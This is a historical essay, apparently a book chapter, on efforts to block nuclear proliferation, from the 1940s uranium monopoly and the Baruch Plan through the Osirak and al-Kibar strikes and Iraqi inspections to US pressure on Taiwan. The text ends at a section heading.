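On 15 March 1945 more than 600 American bombers attacked a uranium-processing plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, in territory that Soviet troops were about to occupy. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, explained in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), that he wanted to keep the plant out of Soviet hands, and that a raid on the German army's headquarters the same day disguised this purpose. The attack was highly visible, but it could serve as covert competition against the Soviet Union, then an American ally, because Germany appeared to be the target.

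The Combined Development Trust, which Roosevelt and Churchill set up in June 1944 and Groves chaired, pursued a similar aim by buying ore. It was meant to secure ore for American and British bombs and keep it from everyone else, so its motives mixed safety with advantage from the start. Its main prize was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, where the best ore was about 65 per cent uranium oxide, compared with a fraction of one per cent in most American ore. Sweden, which had large deposits of poor ore, refused to sell the Trust an option on them.

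In December 1945 Groves told the Secretary of War that the Trust controlled about 97 per cent of the uranium coming from the countries then producing it. He believed that the Soviet Union had very little good ore and might need 20 years to build a bomb. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime research, had estimated three or four years.

Groves's assumption had some basis. In 1940 the Soviet Union had no uranium mines, Waltham writes, and Igor Kurchatov, who would later lead its bomb project, sent young colleagues to buy uranium compounds from photographic shops. The country had only 2 or 3 kilograms of heavy water in 1943, and Groves restricted exports from the United States. Kurchatov's team therefore chose graphite for its first reactor. This design required more uranium, but Soviet industry could supply the graphite. Germany had faced a similar choice and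 stayed with heavy water, whose production its enemies could bomb.

The Trust failed because of low-grade ore. Its 97 per cent was a share of existing output, which was a poor guide to how much uranium a government could mine if it did not care about the cost. The first Soviet reactor took about 50 tonnes of uranium, and the first one built to produce plutonium took about 150. Extracting 200 tonnes from the best Congolese ore takes less than 400 tonnes of rock. With ore that is 0.1 per cent uranium, it takes at least 200,000 tonnes, an enormous amount of work but feasible for a state with forced labour.

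The Soviet Union opened mines in Central Asia and took over those in eastern Germany and at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia. The German mines employed more than 100,000 people at their peak. Soviet scientists searching Germany in 1945 found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide that the Americans had missed, and Kurchatov later said it had saved him a year. His first reactor started up on 25 December 1946, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Weeks earlier, American intelligence had given mid-1953 as the most likely date.

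If 100 tonnes of oxide saved the Soviet project a year, then a shortage of uranium was slowing it, and the Trust may have added to the delay. Any delay it caused was probably short, because most of what the Trust bought came from the Congo, and the Soviet Union would have had difficulty getting Congolese ore even without the Trust.

The ore monopoly also made American officials too confident. The historian Gregg Herken argues in *The Winning Weapon* (1980) that their faith in it made them less willing to compromise on international control. An enforcer that expects its lead to last 20 years has little reason to make concessions or risk an ultimatum.

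The secrecy also did not work well against its main target, the Soviet Union. Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving in the Soviet air force, noticed from the journals in a university library that Western fission scientists had stopped publishing. He concluded that they were working in secret and wrote to warn Stalin. By March 1943 Kurchatov was reading reports from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Allied project. Reed traces the design of the first Soviet reactor to American plans obtained by spies. From 1947 Donald Maclean, a Soviet agent with access to figures on ore supplies, was one of the British diplomats who dealt with joint atomic policy in Washington.

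### The Baruch Plan and Russell's ultimatum

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every mine and factory that could contribute to a bomb, and license and inspect harmless uses of atomic energy. Most of this came from a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had produced for the American government in March. Baruch added that a state that possessed a bomb illegally, kept material for one, or obstructed the authority would be punished without fail, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape. He left the punishments vague, but the only serious one against a great power was war.

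The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only in stages, once the controls were working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty banning the bomb first, with all existing bombs destroyed within three months, and controls afterwards. He refused to give up the veto. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because it needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had a veto.

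Each side was asking the other to go first. Baruch's plan would have begun with a survey of the world's ore, so the Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners map its mines, and by extension its industry, while the Americans kept their bombs. Gromyko's would have had the Americans disarm and then trust a closed country to do the same. The threat of punishment did not solve this, because harsher penalties for cheating could not assure Moscow that it would be safe if it complied. The Trust did not help either, since the United States was secretly buying as much uranium as it could while proposing international ownership of it.

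A milder plan might well have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb, and there is little evidence that he would have given it up under any system of inspection. But this is a guess, because Washington never tried a version without the penalties.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to back the offer with force. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 1946, he argued that a war in which both sides had atomic bombs could destroy civilisation, and that only a world authority with a monopoly of such weapons could prevent one. He expected the United States to be the only nuclear power for a few years, and said it should use that time to form an alliance, invite the Soviet Union to join and, if the Soviets refused, press them to the point of risking war. He thought it fairly certain that Stalin would then agree.

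This was compellence backed by the threat of preventive war. In a letter of May 1948, Russell wrote that such a war would devastate western Europe but would still be worth it. Ray Perkins, a philosopher who examined Russell's statements in the 1990s, stressed that nearly all of them were conditional and that Russell wanted the threat to work without a war. The condition matters morally, but it makes less practical difference than it seems, because Russell's plan required the West to carry out the threat if it failed.

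Groves, who was running the secret purchases, was blunter. In a memorandum of January 1946 he argued that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any power outside its firm alliances have atomic weapons, and would destroy the capacity of any such country that started to make them.

No American government came close to following this advice. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later, most of them in pieces that took trained crews days to assemble. It was sending its soldiers home, while the Red Army could overrun western Europe. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent without forcing surrender. American leaders also found the idea repugnant, and said so in NSC 68, the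 government's strategy review of April 1950. That August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech.

Russell's account of his views changed. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported preventive war a Communist invention. In a BBC interview in 1959 he said the story was "entirely true" and that he did not repent of it. He explained that he had expected the Soviet government to give way, but that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared for the other side to call the bluff. He wrote afterwards in a letter to *The Listener* that he had forgotten ever holding the view. By then both sides had hydrogen bombs, and he was campaigning for nuclear disarmament.

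### China and the option of an anonymous aeroplane

In the early 1960s, the United States had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and China could have done little to stop an attack. American threats had helped prompt China's bomb program. Mao Zedong ordered the development of a bomb in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. According to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), a second crisis in 1958 and the arrival of American nuclear weapons on Taiwan strengthened his resolve.

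The Soviet Union, China's ally, was the first to try to hold back the Chinese bomb project. Soviet engineers had helped to plan a plutonium complex, but the aid agreement began to collapse in June 1959, and the Soviet Union never delivered the key parts or the sample bomb it had promised. China continued alone and completed the uranium route before the plutonium one. As with heavy water and the Soviet Union, withholding what was needed for one route left China free to take another.

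One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese test would probably be the worst event of the decade. William Foster, who headed his disarmament agency, said in 1964 that the president used to think aloud about sending "kind of an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple. This is one official's recollection after Kennedy's death, and McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later insisted that there had only been talk. But in declassified papers, Burr and Richelson found contingency plans for air attacks, an offer of presidential support for CIA action, and evidence that Bundy himself had led the effort.

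The options ranged from open to deniable. Fuhrmann lists a tactical nuclear strike among them. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, came to Washington to discuss raids on the mainland, and Kennedy asked him whether aircraft could drop 300 to 500 commandos on a nuclear site deep in the interior without being shot down. After these talks CIA and Pentagon officials became more interested in covert and paramilitary methods. Sending Taiwanese troops would have given Washington some distance from the attack, though hardly enough to deceive the Chinese government.

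Kennedy preferred to work with the Soviet Union against the Chinese programme. He raised China with Nikita Khrushchev at their Vienna summit in June 1961, without success. In July 1963 he instructed Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate the treaty banning most nuclear tests, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant a military strike or only political pressure. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted.

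The case for an attack also weakened inside the US government. In October 1963, after the planning had already begun, State Department official Robert Johnson completed the first thorough study of what a Chinese bomb would change. He concluded that it would not pose a major threat to American interests or alter the balance of power in East Asia, and that an attack without Soviet support would be politically very damaging. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), the study found that a Chinese bomb "need impose no new military restrictions" on how the United States responded to aggression in Asia. Johnson expected China to continue its border probes and support for revolutionaries much as before. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, he thought the bomb would be useful to Beijing mainly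 as a deterrent against attack on its own territory.

On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. Johnson was campaigning for election as the candidate of restraint. Officials also doubted that they could find all the important facilities. China had at least half a dozen, not the "couple" Kennedy had mentioned, including an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, a fuel plant at Baotou, a reactor complex at Jiuquan and a weapons laboratory in Qinghai. American analysts had assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, but debris from the test on 16 October showed that it had used enriched uranium. An attack based on that assumption could have hit the wrong sites without delaying the bomb.

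### What followed the Chinese test

Most of the political effects that Kennedy's officials had feared did not appear. They had expected Asian governments to move closer to Beijing and loosen their ties with Washington, but no American ally in the region changed sides. China announced on the day of the test that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and it has never used one. The Nautilus Institute's *Military Aspects of a Study of the Implications of a Communist Chinese Nuclear Capability* presents a 1963 study by B. F. Jaeger and M. Weiner, who warned that a Chinese bomb could create political pressure on the United States to limit its response to aggression. Johnson still sent combat troops to Vietnam a few months after the test. He avoided invading the North for fear that China would intervene, but China had intervened in Korea in 1950 without a bomb.

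The worry about proliferation was better founded. India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962, began studying nuclear explosives within weeks of the Chinese test and set one off in 1974. Pakistan then sought a bomb to match India's and, by most accounts, got a weapon design from China in the early 1980s. An attack on China's program in 1964 might have slowed this spread, but it might also have convinced other Asian governments that they needed a deterrent quickly.

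China and the Soviet Union still clashed after China acquired the bomb. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island. Moscow, which had declined to discuss China's nuclear facilities with Kennedy, began to consider striking them. That August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack, and the Americans made clear that they opposed one. Within three years President Nixon visited Beijing to seek a partner against the Soviet Union.

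## Iraq and Syria: sabotage, air strikes and inspections

Kennedy talked about sending an anonymous aeroplane over China but never sent one. Israel had a much weaker target in Iraq, and between 1974 and 1981 it tried diplomacy, then sabotage, then bombing. The United States and the UN later turned to war, seven years of inspections and an invasion. Iraqi scientists have since published memoirs, and inspectors took many of their papers, so researchers can check what each method did to the programme.

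### From sabotage to an air strike

Iraq began negotiating with France for a reactor at the end of 1974. It wanted a gas-graphite model, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 agreed to sell a research reactor, Osirak, with a smaller companion called Isis. Yitzhak Rabin's government in Israel pressed France, Italy and Brazil to stop helping Iraq, without success. Menachem Begin, who became prime minister in 1977, turned to sabotage. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, recruited Iraqi engineers who travelled to France for training, according to Shafaq News' *Seeking to thwart Iraq's nuclear program Israel bombed French warehouse, book claims*. The Mossad also obtained blueprints for the whole reactor, according to Time's *Attack*.

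The explosion at La Seyne-sur-Mer, a port near Toulon, followed in April 1979. An hour later an anonymous caller told French newspapers that environmental activists had done it, but French intelligence did not believe the claim. In his memoir, Michael Ron, a nuclear engineer who had worked at Dimona, attributes the operation to the Mossad and calls it a disappointment because the charges badly damaged the reactor parts but did not destroy them.

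Later events suggest that the delay was closer to six months than to two years. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the blast wrecked the cores of both reactors, yet Isis was running by February 1980 and the first enriched uranium reached Iraq that June. Osirak was still unfinished in June 1981, but by then Iraq had been at war with Iran for nine months, so the sabotage can't account for all of its lateness.

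In June 1980 somebody killed Yahya al-Mashad, an Egyptian engineer working for the Iraqi programme, in his Paris hotel room. The French police never solved the case. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, the fullest statement of the case against the 1981 strike, says that Israeli agents may have killed him and two Iraqi engineers. The killings did not stop the work. In July the American ambassador to Israel, Samuel Lewis, warned Washington that Begin might order a pre-emptive strike. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021) describes his telegram, which has been declassified.

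Iran bombed the Osirak reactor first. Fuhrmann writes that Iran had not been interested when Israel proposed a joint attack in 1977, but Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. On 30 September, two Iranian Phantom jets broke off from a raid on a nearby power station and hit Osirak, causing only light damage, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Wars & Operations*. Iraq responded by saying that the building was now unsafe and keeping international inspectors out for several months, which Iran can't have wanted. Some French technicians stayed and could still see the fuel, and the IAEA later accounted for all of it.

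Israel's raid on 7 June 1981 used eight F-16s, escorted by six F-15s. *The Challenges of U.S. Preventive Military Action* (Eisenstadt 2004) notes that the F-16s were so near the limit of their range that they could not have fought if they had run into trouble. The bombing took less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The heads of the Mossad and of military intelligence had opposed the raid.

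Israel faced few consequences for the raid. Iraq was too busy fighting Iran to retaliate, and the missiles it fired at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War missed. President Reagan approved a plan to condemn Israel harshly but limit the punishment, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Osirak Air Raid*.

### The dispute over the 1981 strike

The case for the strike is that Iraq wanted a bomb, Israel destroyed the centrepiece of its programme, and Iraq still had no bomb when it went to war with an American-led coalition ten years later. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during that war, thanked the pilots for making his job easier. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay to Iraq's programme at up to 15 years, while Eisenstadt estimates several years.

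Reiter replies that Osirak was a poor way to make a bomb. He collected estimates of how much plutonium it could have produced. The last column below shows 5 kilograms divided by each estimate. Five kilograms is the amount needed for one bomb of a sophisticated design, which Iraq may not have been able to build.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |
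| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| French government | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli government | 8 kg | 7–8 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the strike | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

The estimates differ by a factor of 25, largely because they assume different methods. The CIA thought a blanket of uranium around the core could raise plutonium production to 10 kilograms a year, but that Iraq would have had trouble building one without the IAEA or the French noticing. Shortly after the raid, the Congressional Research Service estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it had evaded every inspection.

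Evading inspection would have been hard too. According to Reiter, making enough plutonium for one weapon would have required moving uranium rods weighing up to 20 kilograms in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked at the site and filed reports every day. The reactor would also have used much more fuel than normal research required, and France could have cut off the supply. By the late 1970s the French were already trying to replace the bomb-grade fuel in the contract with "Caramel", which was enriched to only 7 per cent. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021) reports that American documents strongly suggest the Europeans building the reactor had already secretly contained Iraq's ambitions.

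Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was less confident. Inspectors would have come every two weeks at most, and Iraq could have blacked out the cameras by claiming that the war required it, as it did in January 1981. Reiter replies that the French technicians would still have been there. But they had a right to be on the site only until 1989, so his argument is much stronger for the early 1980s than for the years just before the Gulf War. Iraq's conduct in 1990 also supports the doubters. After invading Kuwait, it started a crash programme to divert safeguarded highly enriched fuel, which France and the Soviet Union had supplied for its research reactors, and make a single bomb before inspectors noticed. Iraq still had this fuel after the 1981 raid.

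Israel's warning about fallout from a later attack is also doubtful. Richard Wilson, an American physicist who inspected the ruins in December 1982, rejected it.

### A larger programme, out of sight

After the raid, Saddam Hussein rehabilitated Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, who had been in prison since 1979. He told Jafar that Iraq needed a weapon to deter Israel and would build it in secret. Jafar persuaded him to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disperse and disguise their factories.

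Reiter compares the programme before and after.

| | Before the strike | After the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 400 | 7,000 |
| Money | $400 million | $10 billion |
| Route | Plutonium from a foreign reactor | Enriched uranium from secret plants |
| Inspectors' view of it | Regular visits and resident French technicians | None of the secret sites |

The growth is less decisive than it looks, because some of it would have happened whatever Saddam's motives were. Enriching uranium takes more people and factories than running a reactor that somebody else has built. The two sums of money probably also cover different periods. Much of the evidence comes from former Iraqi scientists with reasons to shape the story. Khidhir Hamza, who has given the most detail, is the least reliable. Saddam's son-in-law called him a professional liar, and David Albright, a former inspector who once wrote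 an article with him, concluded that he exaggerated.

Critics of the strike disagree about what Iraq was doing before 1981, and Hamza's account matters to that disagreement. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* found no weapons programme before the raid. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, she explains that Iraq meant to learn from Osirak and perhaps later acquire a better reactor without safeguards. Reiter, relying on Hamza's memoir, says that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. Without that order, the remaining evidence suggests that Iraq's government wanted a bomb eventually but had not organised itself to build one. In 1975 Saddam had publicly called the French reactors a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

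Tamsett's best argument for the strike is that Iraq lost its reactor, had to enrich uranium instead, and stalled there. The American inspectors' final account, the Duelfer Report of 2004, partly supports him. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), it attributes Iraq's move to secret enrichment by the mid-1980s both to the raid and to Iraq's failure to replace the reactor. So Iraq seems to have lost a few years. It began designing a secret plutonium reactor in 1985, planning to use pumps and heat exchangers salvaged from Osirak, but the project never got beyond paper studies and Iraq dropped it in 1988.

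By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans to build a thousand. Jafar expected to have enough material for one bomb by 1993 or 1994, and Albright later estimated two bombs' worth by 1995. Braut-Hegghammer says that Iraq stood on the threshold of a nuclear capability in 1991, which seems overstated given the single centrifuge and unfinished bomb design. But this programme was far bigger than the one Israel had bombed, German centrifuge experts were helping it, and nobody outside Iraq understood how large it was.

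Reiter thinks that Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 even without the strike, because its engineers had not solved the problems of designing one. If so, the raid can't have kept nuclear weapons out of the Gulf War. Its main effects were to remove a reactor that France was already restricting and to convince Saddam that he needed a programme Israel could not find. Reiter concedes that Saddam might have started one anyway once he realised how little he could get from Osirak, though probably later. The programme stopped when it did because Saddam invaded Kuwait, which Israel could not have counted on in 1981.

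### Inspections backed by force, 1991–1998

American aircraft bombed Iraq's nuclear sites during the 1991 war. Fuhrmann writes that many of the bombs missed and that some sites survived because the United States did not know they existed. Inspectors later found those sites.

The ceasefire terms, in Security Council Resolution 687, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors find and destroy them. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. UN sanctions would keep most of Iraq's oil off the market until it complied, and American forces stayed in the region.

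Iraq at first denied having a nuclear weapons programme. In June 1991 inspectors photographed a truck convoy leaving a military base near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. The trucks carried parts of calutrons, machines that use huge magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The Manhattan Project had used calutrons, but the United States gave them up as wasteful soon after the Second World War, so Western analysts had not thought to look for them. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July. In September another team found papers on weapon design in a Baghdad office, and Iraqi guards trapped the inspectors in the car park for four days before letting them leave with the documents.

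The inspectors then dismantled the programme. In 1992 the IAEA had the buildings blown up at al-Atheer, the main site for weapon design, and by February 1994 it had shipped the last of the highly enriched uranium out of the country. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. In October 1997 the IAEA reported seeing no sign that Iraq could still produce useful quantities of weapon material.

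Force helped, probably most through the war, which made Iraq accept inspectors. In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at the Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing them. But some of the biggest discoveries came through luck. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. The Iraqi government, afraid of what he might say, led inspectors to a chicken farm where it claimed he had hidden over half a million pages of documents. The IAEA learned about the 1990 crash programme as a result.

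The inspectors' success is hard to separate from Iraq's defeat, and few targets will be as weak as Iraq was in 1991. But the inspectors still achieved something that bombers could not, because inspectors can ask to see more of a site and return to it later.

The United States did not assure Saddam that complying would end the pressure on him. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush said that he did not want the sanctions lifted while Saddam was in power. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected ending the sanctions once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. In 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official policy. By then Saddam had little to gain by complying, since he expected Washington to work against him either way.

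American newspapers revealed in January 1999 that American intelligence had also used UNSCOM as cover for eavesdropping on Saddam's security services. The same services guarded Saddam and hid his weapons papers, so the inspectors had a legitimate interest in their conversations. But Iraq had always claimed that the inspectors were spies, and now it had evidence. The eavesdropping was covert competition hidden behind an open agreement, and it made inspections look like a threat to any government that feared an American attack.

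In December 1998 UNSCOM reported that Iraq was still obstructing it. The inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox. Fuhrmann found only one target with any connection to the nuclear programme, a plant that housed machine tools. Iraq did not let the inspectors back in for nearly four years.

### Lost access and the invasion of 2003

The CIA had depended on the inspectors more than it realised. The Senate intelligence committee found in 2004 that after 1998 the United States had no human source of its own inside Iraq reporting on weapons programmes. Analysts had to rely on satellite images, Iraq's purchases abroad, and defectors, some of whom were lying. They had missed the calutrons before 1991 and did not want to underestimate Saddam again.

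Iraq made the inspectors' job harder by secretly destroying much of what it was hiding in the summer of 1991. It did not keep proper records, so it could not later prove that the weapons were gone.

An American intelligence estimate of October 2002 concluded that Iraq had been rebuilding its nuclear programme since about the time the inspectors left, and would probably have a weapon within the decade. Much of the argument rested on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but the Energy Department's specialists, who knew more about centrifuges, correctly thought they were for artillery rockets. If inspectors had been in the rocket factories, there might never have been any question about what the tubes were for.

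But loss of access does not by itself explain the invasion, because the inspectors went back in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, 13 days before the invasion began, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that after three months of inspections his teams had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He also said that letters describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries.

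Jelnov and colleagues assume in their model that an enforcer would rather not attack an empty site. The American government in 2003 did not fit that assumption well. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the main reason for war because everybody could agree on it. Others in the administration wanted to remove a hostile dictator or remake the region's politics, aims that did not depend on what inspectors found.

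American teams searched Iraq for more than a year after the invasion. They concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The inspections had worked, and Iraq was already disarmed when the United States invaded for that purpose.

The costs were enormous compared with any other case of enforcement.

- Nearly 4,500 American military personnel had died by the time American troops withdrew in December 2011.
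- The Iraq Body Count project has documented more than 100,000 violent deaths of Iraqi civilians in the same period.
- A household survey published in *PLOS Medicine* in 2013 put the total number of deaths caused by the war at about half a million, with wide margins of error.
- Congress had provided about $815 billion by 2014, according to its research service.

The money alone is about 80 times what Iraq spent on its nuclear programme after 1981, if Reiter's figure is right. The insurgency that followed the invasion also produced the group that became Islamic State.

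The best defence of the war as enforcement is that Saddam still wanted these weapons and would have tried again once the sanctions collapsed. The Duelfer Report reached the same conclusion. But the invasion has to be compared with continued inspections, which were already under way and cost far less. Other governments also drew a bad lesson from the invasion. In April 2003 North Korea's foreign ministry said Iraq's experience showed that accepting disarmament through inspections invited war instead of preventing it.

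### The reactor at al-Kibar

In March 2007 Mossad agents copied the contents of a Syrian official's computer in Vienna, according to later Israeli and American accounts. They found photographs taken inside a building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor. The building contained an almost complete reactor that resembled the one North Korea had used to make plutonium.

American officials agreed that the Syrian building was a reactor. But according to George W. Bush's memoir, cited in Singh's *The Limits of Military Coercion in Halting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Programme* (2021), the CIA had little confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme. The agency had not found a plant to extract plutonium or a team designing a warhead. After Bush declined to bomb the building, Israel destroyed it on the night of 5–6 September.

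Syria made the first public statement, announcing that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions. A few weeks later, President Bashar al-Assad told the BBC that the strike had hit an unused military building. The attack was therefore public knowledge, but Israel's silence left Assad free to lie about the target. This eased the pressure on him to retaliate, as Carson's theory of secrecy would predict.

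Israel seems to have offered Assad an arrangement. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported in 2009 that Prime Minister Ehud Olmert telephoned the Turkish prime minister after the raid and asked him to pass a message to Damascus. The message was that Israel would not tolerate another reactor but planned no further attack, and that it would not draw attention to the raid if Assad did not. If the report is accurate, Israel avoided the usual weakness of secret coercion by privately telling the target who had attacked it and why, while staying silent in public.

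The secrecy ended in April 2008, when American officials showed Congress and reporters the photographs from inside the building. Syria still did not retaliate. The danger of retaliation may have passed after seven months, or it may never have been great. When Israel openly bombed a militant training camp near Damascus in October 2003, Syria, much the weaker side, responded by complaining to the Security Council. This suggests Syria might have done nothing in 2007 even if Israel had boasted about the raid, though losing a reactor would have been much more humiliating than losing a camp.

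Israel's silence about the attack also helped it abroad. Fuhrmann notes that few leaders condemned the strike, which led some observers to conclude that governments were privately relieved. In 1981, Israel had announced its raid and defended it as a matter of principle, which gave other governments something specific to reject.

Israel was initially worried about how Syria would react to the raid, and it kept the story under military censorship until March 2018. By then Syria was in no position to retaliate, and Olmert and his former defence minister, Barak, were about to publish memoirs. Israel also wanted to warn Iran. Its intelligence minister, Yisrael Katz, said the raid showed that Israel would not let countries that threatened its existence, such as Iran, have nuclear weapons.

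### Whether strikes work only against early programmes

Singh argues that air strikes can stop a nuclear programme only when it is young and secret. A young programme has few buildings, so an attacker can find and destroy them all. Its leaders have invested less and are less sure they can succeed, so they are more likely to give it up after a strike. If the programme is secret, the public and rival politicians do not know there is anything to rebuild. A government with an advanced programme has probably spread out its sites and trained enough people to start again.

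He adds that threats of further strikes are unlikely to help because no assurance against attack would be credible. Without a bomb, the target remains as easy to attack as before, and that vulnerability may be why it wanted one.

Singh counts 29 countries that have pursued nuclear weapons, and three whose programmes have been attacked: Iran, Iraq and Syria. He considers only the Syrian strike a success. As far as anyone knows, Syria never rebuilt the reactor, which supports his view, but the strike may not be the only reason. Syria had relied on North Korea for the technology, and after Israel found one reactor, Syria had reason to expect that Israel would find the next. Syria was also fighting a civil war from 2011, and in 2014 Islamic State overran much of the province where the reactor had stood.

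The comparison with Iraq suggests that a programme's age matters less than Singh's summary implies. Iraq's programme was also young in 1981. It had one important site, depended on foreign suppliers and was years from a bomb, and Singh says that Iraq was much closer in 1991. Yet Saddam responded to the strike by trying harder. The clearest differences from Syria are that Osirak was publicly known and that Israel announced the strike. Saddam had lost the reactor in public, and he had oil money and many scientists to replace it. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

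Whether a programme is at an early stage is also hard to judge before an attack. The Al-Kibar reactor was probably within months of starting up when Israel bombed it. Singh still treats the programme as young, partly because the CIA had so little evidence of work on a weapon, but a well-hidden programme would also have left little evidence.

Braut-Hegghammer's brief reaches a similar conclusion more cautiously. She expects attacks to discourage some governments that have barely begun, to have mixed effects on those in between, and to speed up those that have already mastered the whole process of making nuclear fuel. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis and notes that the target's other enemies and worries will also affect the result. Unlike Singh's list of deliberate attacks, hers leaves out raids that were part of a wider war between the two countries' armies, such as those between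 Iran and Iraq, but includes Vemork.

Iraq's programme was both advanced and hidden, yet it ended after 1991, which is hard to reconcile with any rule based on a programme's age and secrecy. Bombing alone did not end it, which is consistent with Singh's claim about strikes. It ended through a combination of force and inspectors who had the right to go anywhere. An enforcer that can get inspectors into the country may therefore have a chance even against an advanced programme.

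That leaves al-Kibar as the only peacetime strike on a programme that was both young and secret. One success is weak evidence that such strikes usually work, because even if they failed two times in three, a single attempt would have a one-in-three chance of succeeding.

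## Taiwan and Libya: secret intelligence and private pressure

Taiwan and Libya each gave up a secret nuclear weapons programme without anyone bombing it. In both cases, intelligence services secretly collected evidence, and officials then confronted the government in private. Each government knew who was pressing it and what it had to do, and its leaders could back down without public humiliation.

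### Taiwan's broken promises

Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* reports that Taiwan's president, Chiang Kai-shek, started a secret nuclear project under the defence ministry two years after China's 1964 nuclear test. In 1969, Canada sold Taiwan a research reactor of the same type as the one that later supplied the plutonium for India's first nuclear test. Taiwan still needed a plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel, and it spent almost 20 years trying to buy or build one.

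Taiwan wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons quickly, without keeping a stockpile. This made the programme hard to prove, because nearly every part of it had a civilian explanation. Declassified cables in two collections, *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (Burr, 1999) and *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007), show that the United States objected repeatedly and almost always in secret.

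| Year | What worried Washington | What Taiwan did |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Talks with a West German firm about a reprocessing plant | Dropped the purchase after the firm pulled out |
| 1976 | A secret effort to acquire reprocessing technology | Promised to stop all such work |
| 1977 | Suspicious activity at its nuclear research institute | Agreed to redirect the research towards power generation |
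| 1978 | Signs of secret uranium enrichment | Declared that it had no intention of developing a nuclear weapon |

Chiang Ching-kuo, the president's son and by then premier, complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". The work resumed, so *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (Burr, 2007) is generous in calling the campaign successful. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun, the head of the armed forces, ordered the institute to reach the point where it could produce weapons within three to six months. The military did not expect to hold out longer than that against a Chinese attack, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*.

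### Chang Hsien-yi and the pressure of 1988

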